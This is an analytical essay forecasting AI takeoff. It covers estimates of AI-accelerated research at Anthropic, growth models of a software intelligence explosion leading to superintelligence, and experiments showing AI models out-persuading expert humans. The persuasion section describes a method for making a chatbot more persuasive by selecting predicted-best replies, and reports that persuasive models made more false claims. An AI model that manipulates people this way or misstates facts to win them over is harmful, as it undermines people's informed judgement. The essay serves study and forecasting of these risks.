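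Developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken when they ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy. Fixed tasks, like the one METR later used to compare Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, at least stop participants from choosing what to submit.

The trials don't refute the twelvefold figure, because they studied open-source programmers using the public tools of 2025, while Anthropic's employees were using an unreleased model from autumn 2026. The trials are still a reason to be cautious about self-reports, but they don't provide a usable estimate of Anthropic's current uplift.

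### How much of the acceleration is compute?

One possible objection to METR's 80% is that Anthropic has been adding chips as well as better AI, and researchers need chips for their experiments. A formula in Kwa's note for METR shows how much this could matter:

Progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Kwa credits the exponents to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. If extra compute explains most of the acceleration, AI's share falls below half.

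Compute has a large effect in this formula. According to Kwa's note, compute is tripling every year, which contributes a factor of 3^0.45, or 1.64. On a logarithmic scale, where the contributions of compute and AI add up, that looks like about three quarters of the measured speed-up of 1.9, leaving a quarter for AI.

But compute was also growing fast before October 2025, which helped produce the old pace. In Cotra's account, steady growth in staff and chips had been just enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, so only compute growth above the earlier trend can explain an acceleration. To account for half of a 1.9-fold speed-up, which is a factor of about 1.37 because 1.37 squared is about 1.9, Anthropic's research compute would have to be about twice what the old trend predicts, because 2^0.45 is about 1.37.

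METR's finding on training compute doesn't rule this out, because the objection concerns chips used for experiments, and a company can move chips between training and experiments or buy more for research alone. METR saw detailed compute figures and still guessed 80%, which is some evidence against the objection, but a reader without those figures can't tell how far research compute has departed from its trend. A forecaster should probably give AI somewhat less than 80% of the credit and allow a real chance that its share is below half.

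If AI is responsible for less than half of the acceleration, it contributes a speed-up of less than 1.4, rather than 1.7. The cause also affects whether the acceleration can continue. Extra chips sustain it only while the company keeps adding them faster than it used to. Acceleration from AI may grow without any change in spending, because better AI can help build still better AI.

### Turning the report into dates

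Lifland and colleagues took the 1.7 and estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive, using several simple methods and one elaborate one.

| Method | What it extends | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of improvement, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff's self-reported uplift, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
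| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The growing effect of each point of ECI on software research | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Software improving itself on a fixed stock of chips | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Simulated histories that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

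The research-taste method gives two dates because only one version allows for uncertainty in its parameters. The method based on index points gives two dates because nobody is sure how much AI was helping a year ago. The date is December if the staff's self-reports are accurate. If AI was giving no meaningful help a year ago, all of today's speed-up has appeared since then, so the trend is steeper and the date moves to July. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year if a software-only singularity happens, so it is hardly evidence that one will.

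Most of these methods leave out the extra progress that automation itself would cause, so they underestimate the speed of future progress if everything else in them is right. The labour-uplift method also has a bias in the opposite direction, because staff probably exaggerate how much AI speeds up their work. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, separately extrapolated the automation data and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year.

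The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than the length of the table suggests, because the self-reports, the automation levels and the figure of 1.7 all come from Anthropic. An error in the company's data or an unusual year there would move several dates together.

The elaborate method keeps the AI Futures Model and the settings behind the group's August forecasts, but discards every simulated history that doesn't match the speed-up of 1.7. Very few histories remain, because even in Kokotajlo's version a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance, so fewer than 40 of 1,000 histories would have reached it.

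The few surviving histories are unusual in other ways too. In the median one, AI was already as good as a median researcher at choosing experiments in September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that models couldn't design a single AI evaluation good enough for its staff to use. Anthropic's employees also told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far. If AI's judgement is weaker than it is in the surviving histories, something else produced the 1.7, and the model's date of February 2027 is too early.

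Adding a second condition, that the speed-up was only 1.2 in May 2026, makes the date later. Most histories that reach 1.7 by November climb faster over the summer than one that starts from 1.2 in May, and a slower climb leaves further to go. Lifland and colleagues could not firmly establish why their model had missed the acceleration. Until they do, the simple extrapolations to the second half of 2027 deserve more weight than the filtered model.

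Any of these dates could still slip if research runs into a limit. METR saw no sign that algorithms, chips or data would hold Anthropic back significantly in the next twelve months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it isn't confident that it has found them all.

In their final forecasts, which also draw on evidence outside these models, Lifland and colleagues all expect SAR to arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

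All of these figures assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, which was a real possibility when the group published them. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow the pace of improvement. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it. Someone who accepts everything in METR's report but thinks the companies may act on Amodei's call should still give SAR in 2027 a lower probability than Lifland and colleagues do.

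## Forecasting takeoff speed with a growth model

In the 2028 story, AI goes from matching a company's best researchers to far surpassing everyone within six months. No company has yet handed its whole research programme to AI, so forecasters can't judge from past trends whether that is realistic. Instead, they take the equations economists use for technological progress, replace the human researchers with AI, and calculate what happens when it improves itself. They usually hold the stock of chips fixed, because a chip factory takes years to build, while a company can start using better software almost at once.

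### The feedback loop

Suppose a company runs AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips. "Software" measures how much research labour those chips supply, so doubling it is as good as running twice as many copies of the AI researchers. As they improve the software, the company gets more research labour to improve it further, but good ideas also get harder to find.

The returns to research, r, measure the balance between these two effects. r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes the software four times as good. If r is 0.5, cumulative effort has to quadruple to make the software twice as good.

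In general, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each software doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the company also starts each doubling with twice as much labour, which halves the time a given amount of work takes. Putting the two together:

Time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

For r = 0.7 the factor is 1.35, so each doubling takes about a third longer than the last. For r = 1.2 it is 0.89, so each doubling takes 11% less time. At r = 1 the work and the workforce grow equally fast, and software keeps doubling at regular intervals. Progress therefore speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

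If the first doubling takes four months, the difference soon becomes large:

| r | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 58 months | 18 years |
| 1 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 1.4 months | 25 months |

With r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 37 months. Nobody expects infinitely good software, so a usable model needs an upper limit.

The simple formula also assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done in a day. In practice, they duplicate one another's work and wait for the same experiments. Modellers allow for this by multiplying the exponent by p, the number of times the pace of progress doubles when labour doubles. If p is 0.3, the factors for r = 0.7 and r = 1.2 become 1.09 and 0.97. Progress still speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1, but much more gradually.

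### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts recent efficiency growth at about 2.5-fold a year and the growth of research staff at about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale the ratio is 1.07. Tadepalli also collects older estimates from several fields:

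| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Recent AI models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

The chess figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ege Erdil (the sceptic in Patel's debate) and two colleagues. The figures for language models and vision come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). In an earlier paper, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave a range of 1 to 4.

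Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic.

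All of these estimates treat the quality and quantity of researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates efficiency, meaning how much work AI does per chip on tasks it can already do, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do at all. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans delay everything else. If only capability improves, the company spreads a fixed population of AI researchers over more tasks.

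Tadepalli estimates capability using METR's time horizons and calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. This gives a return of 3.45 for capability, well above the required 1, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out a possible shortage of chips for experiments.

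### Three or ten years of progress in one

The value of r indicates whether progress speeds up, but a forecaster also needs to know its initial speed and when it has to stop. Davidson and Thomas Houlden include both in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900.

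| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p, the effect of more labour on the pace | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

To estimate the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden drew on a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers implied a factor of 10 when they were asked directly and 28 when they were asked about each source of speed-up separately. A simple economic formula gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI will have found the easiest improvements before full automation arrives. Weaker AI may already be finding such improvements at Anthropic.

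Their median for r comes from a chain of adjustments. They began with 1.4, an estimate from computer vision, doubled it because better training makes AI smarter as well as more numerous, and raised it to 4 to account for techniques applied after training. They then cut it to 3 because experiments would have to share a fixed stock of chips, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get bigger machines for discovering new methods. Last, they subtracted 0.5 for returns getting worse by 2030. Most of these steps are guesses, and some are large enough to change the answer. Without the doubling, the chain ends well below 1.

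The limits are even more speculative. The simulation assumes that the first fully automated AI researcher needs about 10^28 FLOP of training, so matching the human brain's 10^24 would be an improvement of about four powers of ten. Davidson and Houlden allow for another four to ten, partly because brains get little data for their size and much of that data is irrelevant. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so each power of ten counts as a year of progress. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

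| Progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

A "year's worth" here means progress from software and chips together. Davidson and Houlden assume that each has supplied half, so if chips don't improve, three years' worth requires six years of software progress.

The one-year column depends little on the feedback loop. Fitting six or twenty years of software progress into one year requires software to improve six or twenty times as fast as before. Davidson and Houlden treat every doubling of the initial speed-up between 2 and 32 as equally likely. That assumption alone gives a 60% chance that the speed-up exceeds 6 and a 17% chance that it exceeds 20. These figures almost match the simulation's results because progress accelerates in some runs and fades in others, and over a year the two effects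 roughly cancel. The four-month column depends more on the feedback loop. Fitting twenty years of software progress into four months requires software to improve 60 times as fast as before. No initial speed-up in the range is that large, so the runs that achieve this need r to be above 1.

Applying this to the 2028 story requires an estimate of how many years' worth of progress would produce superintelligence. Forethought quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who estimates that six years' worth might produce AI researchers whose lead over the top human expert is about three times the top expert's lead over a median one. By that measure, the story needs six years' worth of progress in six months. Ten years' worth in four months would be more than enough, so the simulation's 12% chance of that is a lower bound. Six years' worth in six months would have to include at least three in some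 four-month stretch, so the 41% chance of that is an upper bound. The chance is therefore somewhere between 12% and 41%, provided that AI research is fully automated and nobody pauses to check the results.

### Hardware, partial automation and research taste

Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy covers the earlier period, from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks. In that model, companies also buy more chips, and AI helps design better ones. Davidson guessed that full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times as much was plausible.

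Successive versions of the calculation show how much the feedback matters. Rising human investment alone gives about half a power of ten a year, so four powers of ten take eight years. A more careful treatment of the same investment gives 12 years. Including AI's partial automation of work on software, chips and the rest of the economy reduces this to five. Drawing the uncertain inputs at random gives a median of about three years, with an 80% range from ten months to twelve and a half years. Much of the speed-up therefore comes before full automation. Davidson and Houlden's main model starts at full automation, so it leaves that part out. When they added a gradual run-up, along with more favourable values for r and the limits, the chance of ten years' worth of progress in one year rose from 18% to 32%.

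The AI Futures Model treats research taste as the main driver of takeoff. An Automated Coder lets a company run experiments as fast as its chips allow. After that, extra coding ability helps less and less because chips limit the experiments, so further progress has to come from better taste. The model estimates that progress from how much more a top researcher gets out of an experiment than a median researcher does, how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute, and how fast new ideas get harder to find.

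Taste alone, without better coding or more chips, would produce explosive growth if each doubling of AI's contribution took less time than the last. In the December 2025 version, with Eli Lifland's settings, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last in the median case, but less time in 38% of simulations. The company's stock of chips also grows in the model, so superintelligence can still arrive quickly without such an explosion. It followed the Automated Coder within a year in 26% of simulations and within three years in 43%. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and building hardware and in the wider economy.

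These figures agree fairly well with Forethought's, though several of the modellers rely on the same few interviews with AI researchers.

### Whether labour can replace experiments

If the company has a million brilliant researchers and the same number of chips for experiments as before, most of them may spend their time waiting. Economists describe how well one input can stand in for another with a constant-elasticity formula:

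Pace = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Compute, labour and the pace are all set to 1 today. The exponent ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the remaining compute term sets a ceiling on the pace.

| σ | ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
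|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 32 | None |

Researchers at Epoch AI raised this as an objection to a software explosion, citing an estimate of about 0.7 for labour and machinery in American manufacturing. That value would cap software progress at about six times its present pace, no matter how many AI researchers the company had or how clever they were.

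Davidson replies in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that manufacturing data are a poor guide. They cover cases where the ratio of labour to machinery varies by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson finds a ceiling below ten implausible and expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0, based on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, such as running smaller experiments and stopping failed ones early.

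Davidson thinks the ceiling matters little at first in that range. The table partly supports this, because a thousandfold increase in labour still makes progress at least ten times as fast. But it makes progress 32 times as fast if ρ is 0, and with a threefold difference in speed, the same progress could take four months instead of a year. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute grows 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

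### An estimate that reverses

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI research itself, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that time compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily substitute between compute and researchers should respond by using far more compute per employee, and the size of the response gives σ. They estimated σ at 2.58, which means that labour can replace compute easily.

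They then assumed instead that researchers learn little from small experiments and need ones close to the size of the company's largest models. Those experiments have become more expensive, because the largest models have grown faster than compute has become cheaper. When they replaced raw compute with the number of such experiments, the estimate fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

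If σ is above 1, limited compute does not prevent a software explosion, and whether one happens depends on r. If σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could have set off the explosion without AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the lower estimate badly wrong. The higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the dividing line, when they calculated compute prices differently, although they describe all their checks as giving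 qualitatively similar results.

Whitfill and Wu offer one reason to favour the low figure. Adding the size of training runs to the analysis made a huge difference, and it should have made none if raw compute were the right measure. Against the low figure, Davidson had already pointed out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world has enough compute to run fell over the previous decade, while algorithms kept improving. Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Doubling both inputs in the formula doubles the pace whatever σ is, so the ceiling rises as software improves.

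That reply works only if researchers can keep learning about much more capable models from experiments at a fixed level of capability. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to large ones, but nobody knows how far such extrapolation remains reliable. An AI company could find out by checking how often its small experiments correctly predicted what worked at full scale.

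Compute can prevent an explosion even without a hard ceiling. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function that Cotra used, and Ho and Whitfill give compute an exponent of about two thirds. A doubling of labour alone then counts as only a third of a doubling of research effort, which cuts r about threefold. Their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would become 0.4 to 0.6. Davidson and Houlden corrected for the same problem but reduced r only from 4 to 3. The difference between cutting r by a quarter and cutting it by two thirds is enough to decide whether progress speeds up or fades, and there is very little evidence about which is right.

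### Waiting for the next round

The standard equations treat improvement as continuous, but real AI systems improve in rounds because people or AI systems must design, train and test each model before it can help develop the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a round the generation time.

If rounds can never be shorter than some minimum, only a finite number fit before any given date, so software can't become infinitely good by then, however much each round adds. Growth can still be faster than exponential. For software to become infinitely good by a given date, the rounds must shrink quickly enough that their total length is finite. Rounds of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year, and so on, take two years in total, but the total for rounds of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, grows without limit.

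The generation time matters in practice, unlike the infinity. Large training runs can now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. At that length, the 2028 story has room for two generations in six months, and each would have to bring three years' worth of progress. Companies could avoid the wait by improving an existing model after its main training, or by using some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. Davidson and Houlden tried a version in which training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles. This changed their one-year results by no more than two percentage points, but it assumes that training can keep getting shorter.

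Another gap in the equations is that they assume doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, even when there are already billions of them. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI points this out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), using the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, then install them, then test them.

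Trammell therefore treats the tools for dividing up and recombining research as a separate input. If these tools improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual results hold. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve even more slowly, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. An r above 1 is then necessary for an explosion but not sufficient.

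AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the old ones know. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain but not to eliminate the coordination problem. One way to measure the problem would be to give progressively larger groups of AI agents the same task for a fixed time, such as making a small language model train faster, and see when extra agents start repeating one another's work.

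### Which inputs decide between months and decades

The table below applies Davidson and Houlden's equations to the six years' worth of progress that might separate an automated researcher from superintelligence. They assume that software had been doubling every three months, so six years' worth is 48 doublings. The starting case has an eightfold initial speed-up, r = 1.2, p = 0.3, a fixed stock of chips and no nearby limit on progress.

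| Assumption changed | Time for six years' worth of progress |
|---|---|
| None | 9 months |
| Initial speed-up is 32 | 2 months |
| Initial speed-up is 2 | 3 years |
| p is 0.6 | 5 months |
| p is 0.15 | 12 months |
| r is 2.4 | 3 months |
| r is 1 | 18 months |
| r is 0.7 | 24 years |
| r is 0.4 | Effectively never |
| r falls to zero at a limit 11 years' worth away | 2.2 years |
| Experiments cap software progress at six times its old pace | At least 2 years |
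| r is 0.7, but chips keep improving and multiplying as before | 4 to 5 years |
| r is 0.4, but chips keep improving and multiplying as before | About 8 years |

Only r can lengthen the predicted takeoff from months to decades, and even a low r does so only if the supply of chips also stops growing. Chips have supplied half of all progress and would otherwise continue to do so. A small initial speed-up, a cap on the pace or a nearby limit would each lengthen takeoff from months to two or three years, which is enough to rule out the six-month takeoff in the 2028 story. A takeoff of several decades would need something outside these equations, such as a ban on new data centres or a missing ability that more efficient software doesn't bring.

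The six-month takeoff requires either several inputs to be better than their medians or one to be much better. The input most worth measuring is how fast the efficiency of leading models is improving, since r depends on it directly. Tadepalli finds that learning this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Published estimates of this rate differ by about a factor of ten.

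## Forecasting superhuman persuasion

Takeoff models have no term for persuasion, so a forecaster needs other evidence for that part of the 2028 story. Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The prediction specifies an order of events but has no date or test. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman explained why accidental persuasion by AI worries him more than an intentional takeover.

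Early experiments gave the prediction little support. Linch cites a 2024 test by Anthropic in which Claude 3 was about as persuasive as people, and a 2025 review of seven studies that found no significant difference between language models and humans. By 2026, AI was more persuasive than people in at least one setting, short text conversations.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran the most demanding test so far in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026, revised in November). Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting data.

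In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The persuader was either a human or one of several leading AI models, chosen at random, and participants weren't told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard, including a top prize of £1,000 for every group except the random laypeople. The 87 selected laypeople were the best of 1,154 who had competed in a four-round persuasion tournament. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid research time. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm, earned £140 an hour and had typically held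 about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models shifted opinion by about 13 points. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

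These figures allow a rough check against the AI Futures Project's standard for superintelligence, which requires an AI's lead over the best human to be twice the best human's lead over the median professional. The best individual, a coached debater, shifted opinion by an estimated 9.9 points, three more than the average canvasser and four fewer than the AI. In this setting, then, the AI's lead over the best human is about 1.3 times the best human's lead over a typical professional, still short of the required two.

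### Speed, length and real money

Coaching barely helped the debaters. In two four-hour sessions, they practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and looked up what the AI would have written in their place. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation but became only one point more persuasive, a gain that could be due to chance.

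Limiting the AI to human message length and speed made far more difference. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues imposed the limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take 1.7.

The AI's lead therefore seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones, and those who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

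These experiments covered only text, and the advantage may not carry over to speech. A listener takes in perhaps 150 words a minute whoever is talking, which would remove much of the advantage in a boardroom or a ministry. The software also limited the humans slightly by preventing them from pasting in prepared passages or typing while waiting for a reply, both of which a campaign worker could do.

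The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3p and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p, so the AI was more than three times as effective. The exact multiple is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5p to 11.6p.

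Most of the extra money came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI, so forecasters should expect the AI to have a much smaller lead in the number of donors than in the amount raised.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

A political campaign compares a chatbot with the advertisements it would otherwise buy. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 participants.

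In an August 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, some participants watched a video of up to a minute in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with four chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. The chatbots also raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. This second comparison is weaker because a technical fault had left the advertisement blank, so the researchers took its effect from an earlier experiment and adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants.

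The chatbots also had more time with people. They typically wrote over 600 words across seven turns, which is more than a one-minute video can convey. The comparison is still fair, but it applies only to campaigns that can get voters to chat for that long.

In November 2025 the team tested newer models, this time without an advertisement for comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted support by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability are driving a substantial increase in persuasiveness. Their data don't clearly establish this, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than its predecessor on immigration and only slightly better on the minimum wage. The two rounds also aren't comparable, since the models in the second experiment always argued against people's existing views.

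The results also complicate the explanation that models persuade people by making many claims. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers did not change opinions more. Opinions did change more in conversations that suggested an action, such as signing a petition, but models may have made those suggestions because people were already changing their minds. It seems safer to conclude that being able to write a lot quickly helps than to conclude that facts always help.

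### What makes a model more persuasive

If persuasiveness grew with general capability, a forecaster could read its future off the trends in time horizons or effective compute. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this with 19 models, 707 political issues and three experiments that counted 76,977 British participants in total. Some of the changes they studied mattered much more than others:

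| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |
| A newer GPT-4o of the same size, with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| A second model choosing the most persuasive reply, for open models | 2.3 |
| The same, for commercial models | 0.6 |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 |

Post-training is everything a developer does to change a model's behaviour after the main training run. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase in training compute, even a thousandfold increase would add less than five points. OpenAI got most of that from one update to GPT-4o, apparently without trying to make it more persuasive. Jumps like this are hard to forecast because they depend on what a company decides to train for.

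The fourth row of the table describes an attempt to make a chatbot more persuasive. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicted how far each possible reply would change someone's mind. They then had the chatbot generate at least 12 replies per turn and send the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with an earlier GPT-4o. Restrictions at the largest companies would therefore not keep others from using persuasive AI.

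The small effect of tailoring is surprising, given how much people have worried about it since the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Other findings are mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another that found only small effects. Giving a model someone's age and party may make it little more persuasive, but that is almost no evidence about how persuasive it would be with access to five years of their email.

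More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information and 78% otherwise. The inaccuracy doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive, though. When the researchers told a Llama model to invent facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

Combining the best model, prompt and training gave an estimated shift of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average set-up. The leading models in the 2026 contests produced shifts of about 13 points in a similar format. The comparison is loose because the issues and participants differed, but persuasiveness in short chats has clearly not been doubling every few months the way time horizons have.

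### From a paid chat to a campaign

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls these experiments "easy-mode persuasion". Participants had agreed to a political conversation and were paid to read it. A participant in the 2026 contests read about 1,900 words from the AI, at 294 words a message over six or seven turns. Few people would read that much from a stranger who texted them about housing policy. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also calls persuasiveness the easy part. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing an opinion they already hold is harder still.

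Trust also works differently outside a study. Tadepalli thinks participants treat the AI as a reliable source by default and probably don't hold their views strongly. The human persuaders were also strangers, so an AI that is more persuasive than they are might still be less persuasive than a friend or a family doctor. Labelling a message as AI-generated has not made it less persuasive so far, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, so this expected obstacle looks weak.

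Participants also gave their second rating before the other side could reply, whereas voters hear from both sides for months. Both sides can use chatbots, and if two equally good systems argue opposite cases to the same people, much of their effect should cancel out.

The effects of persuasion also fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment had a new £1 to give away, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they did with it.

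If people kept losing 60% of the remaining change every month, only 1% would be left after five months. About 14% of the change produced by the AI was left, so the loss probably slows after the first few weeks, and a small part of the change may last.

The effect of these obstacles on a campaign is easy to estimate:

Changed intentions = people contacted × share who reply × share of those who change their minds

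Tadepalli mentions a 2026 campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied to its chatbot's text messages. In experiments before the 2024 US election, about one in 25 American participants changed how they said they would vote, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). At these rates, a campaign that texts a million voters would get 17,000 conversations and about 680 changed intentions, some of which would fade before election day. Doubling the AI's persuasiveness would add another 680 changed intentions, while raising the reply rate to 10% would add more than 3,000.

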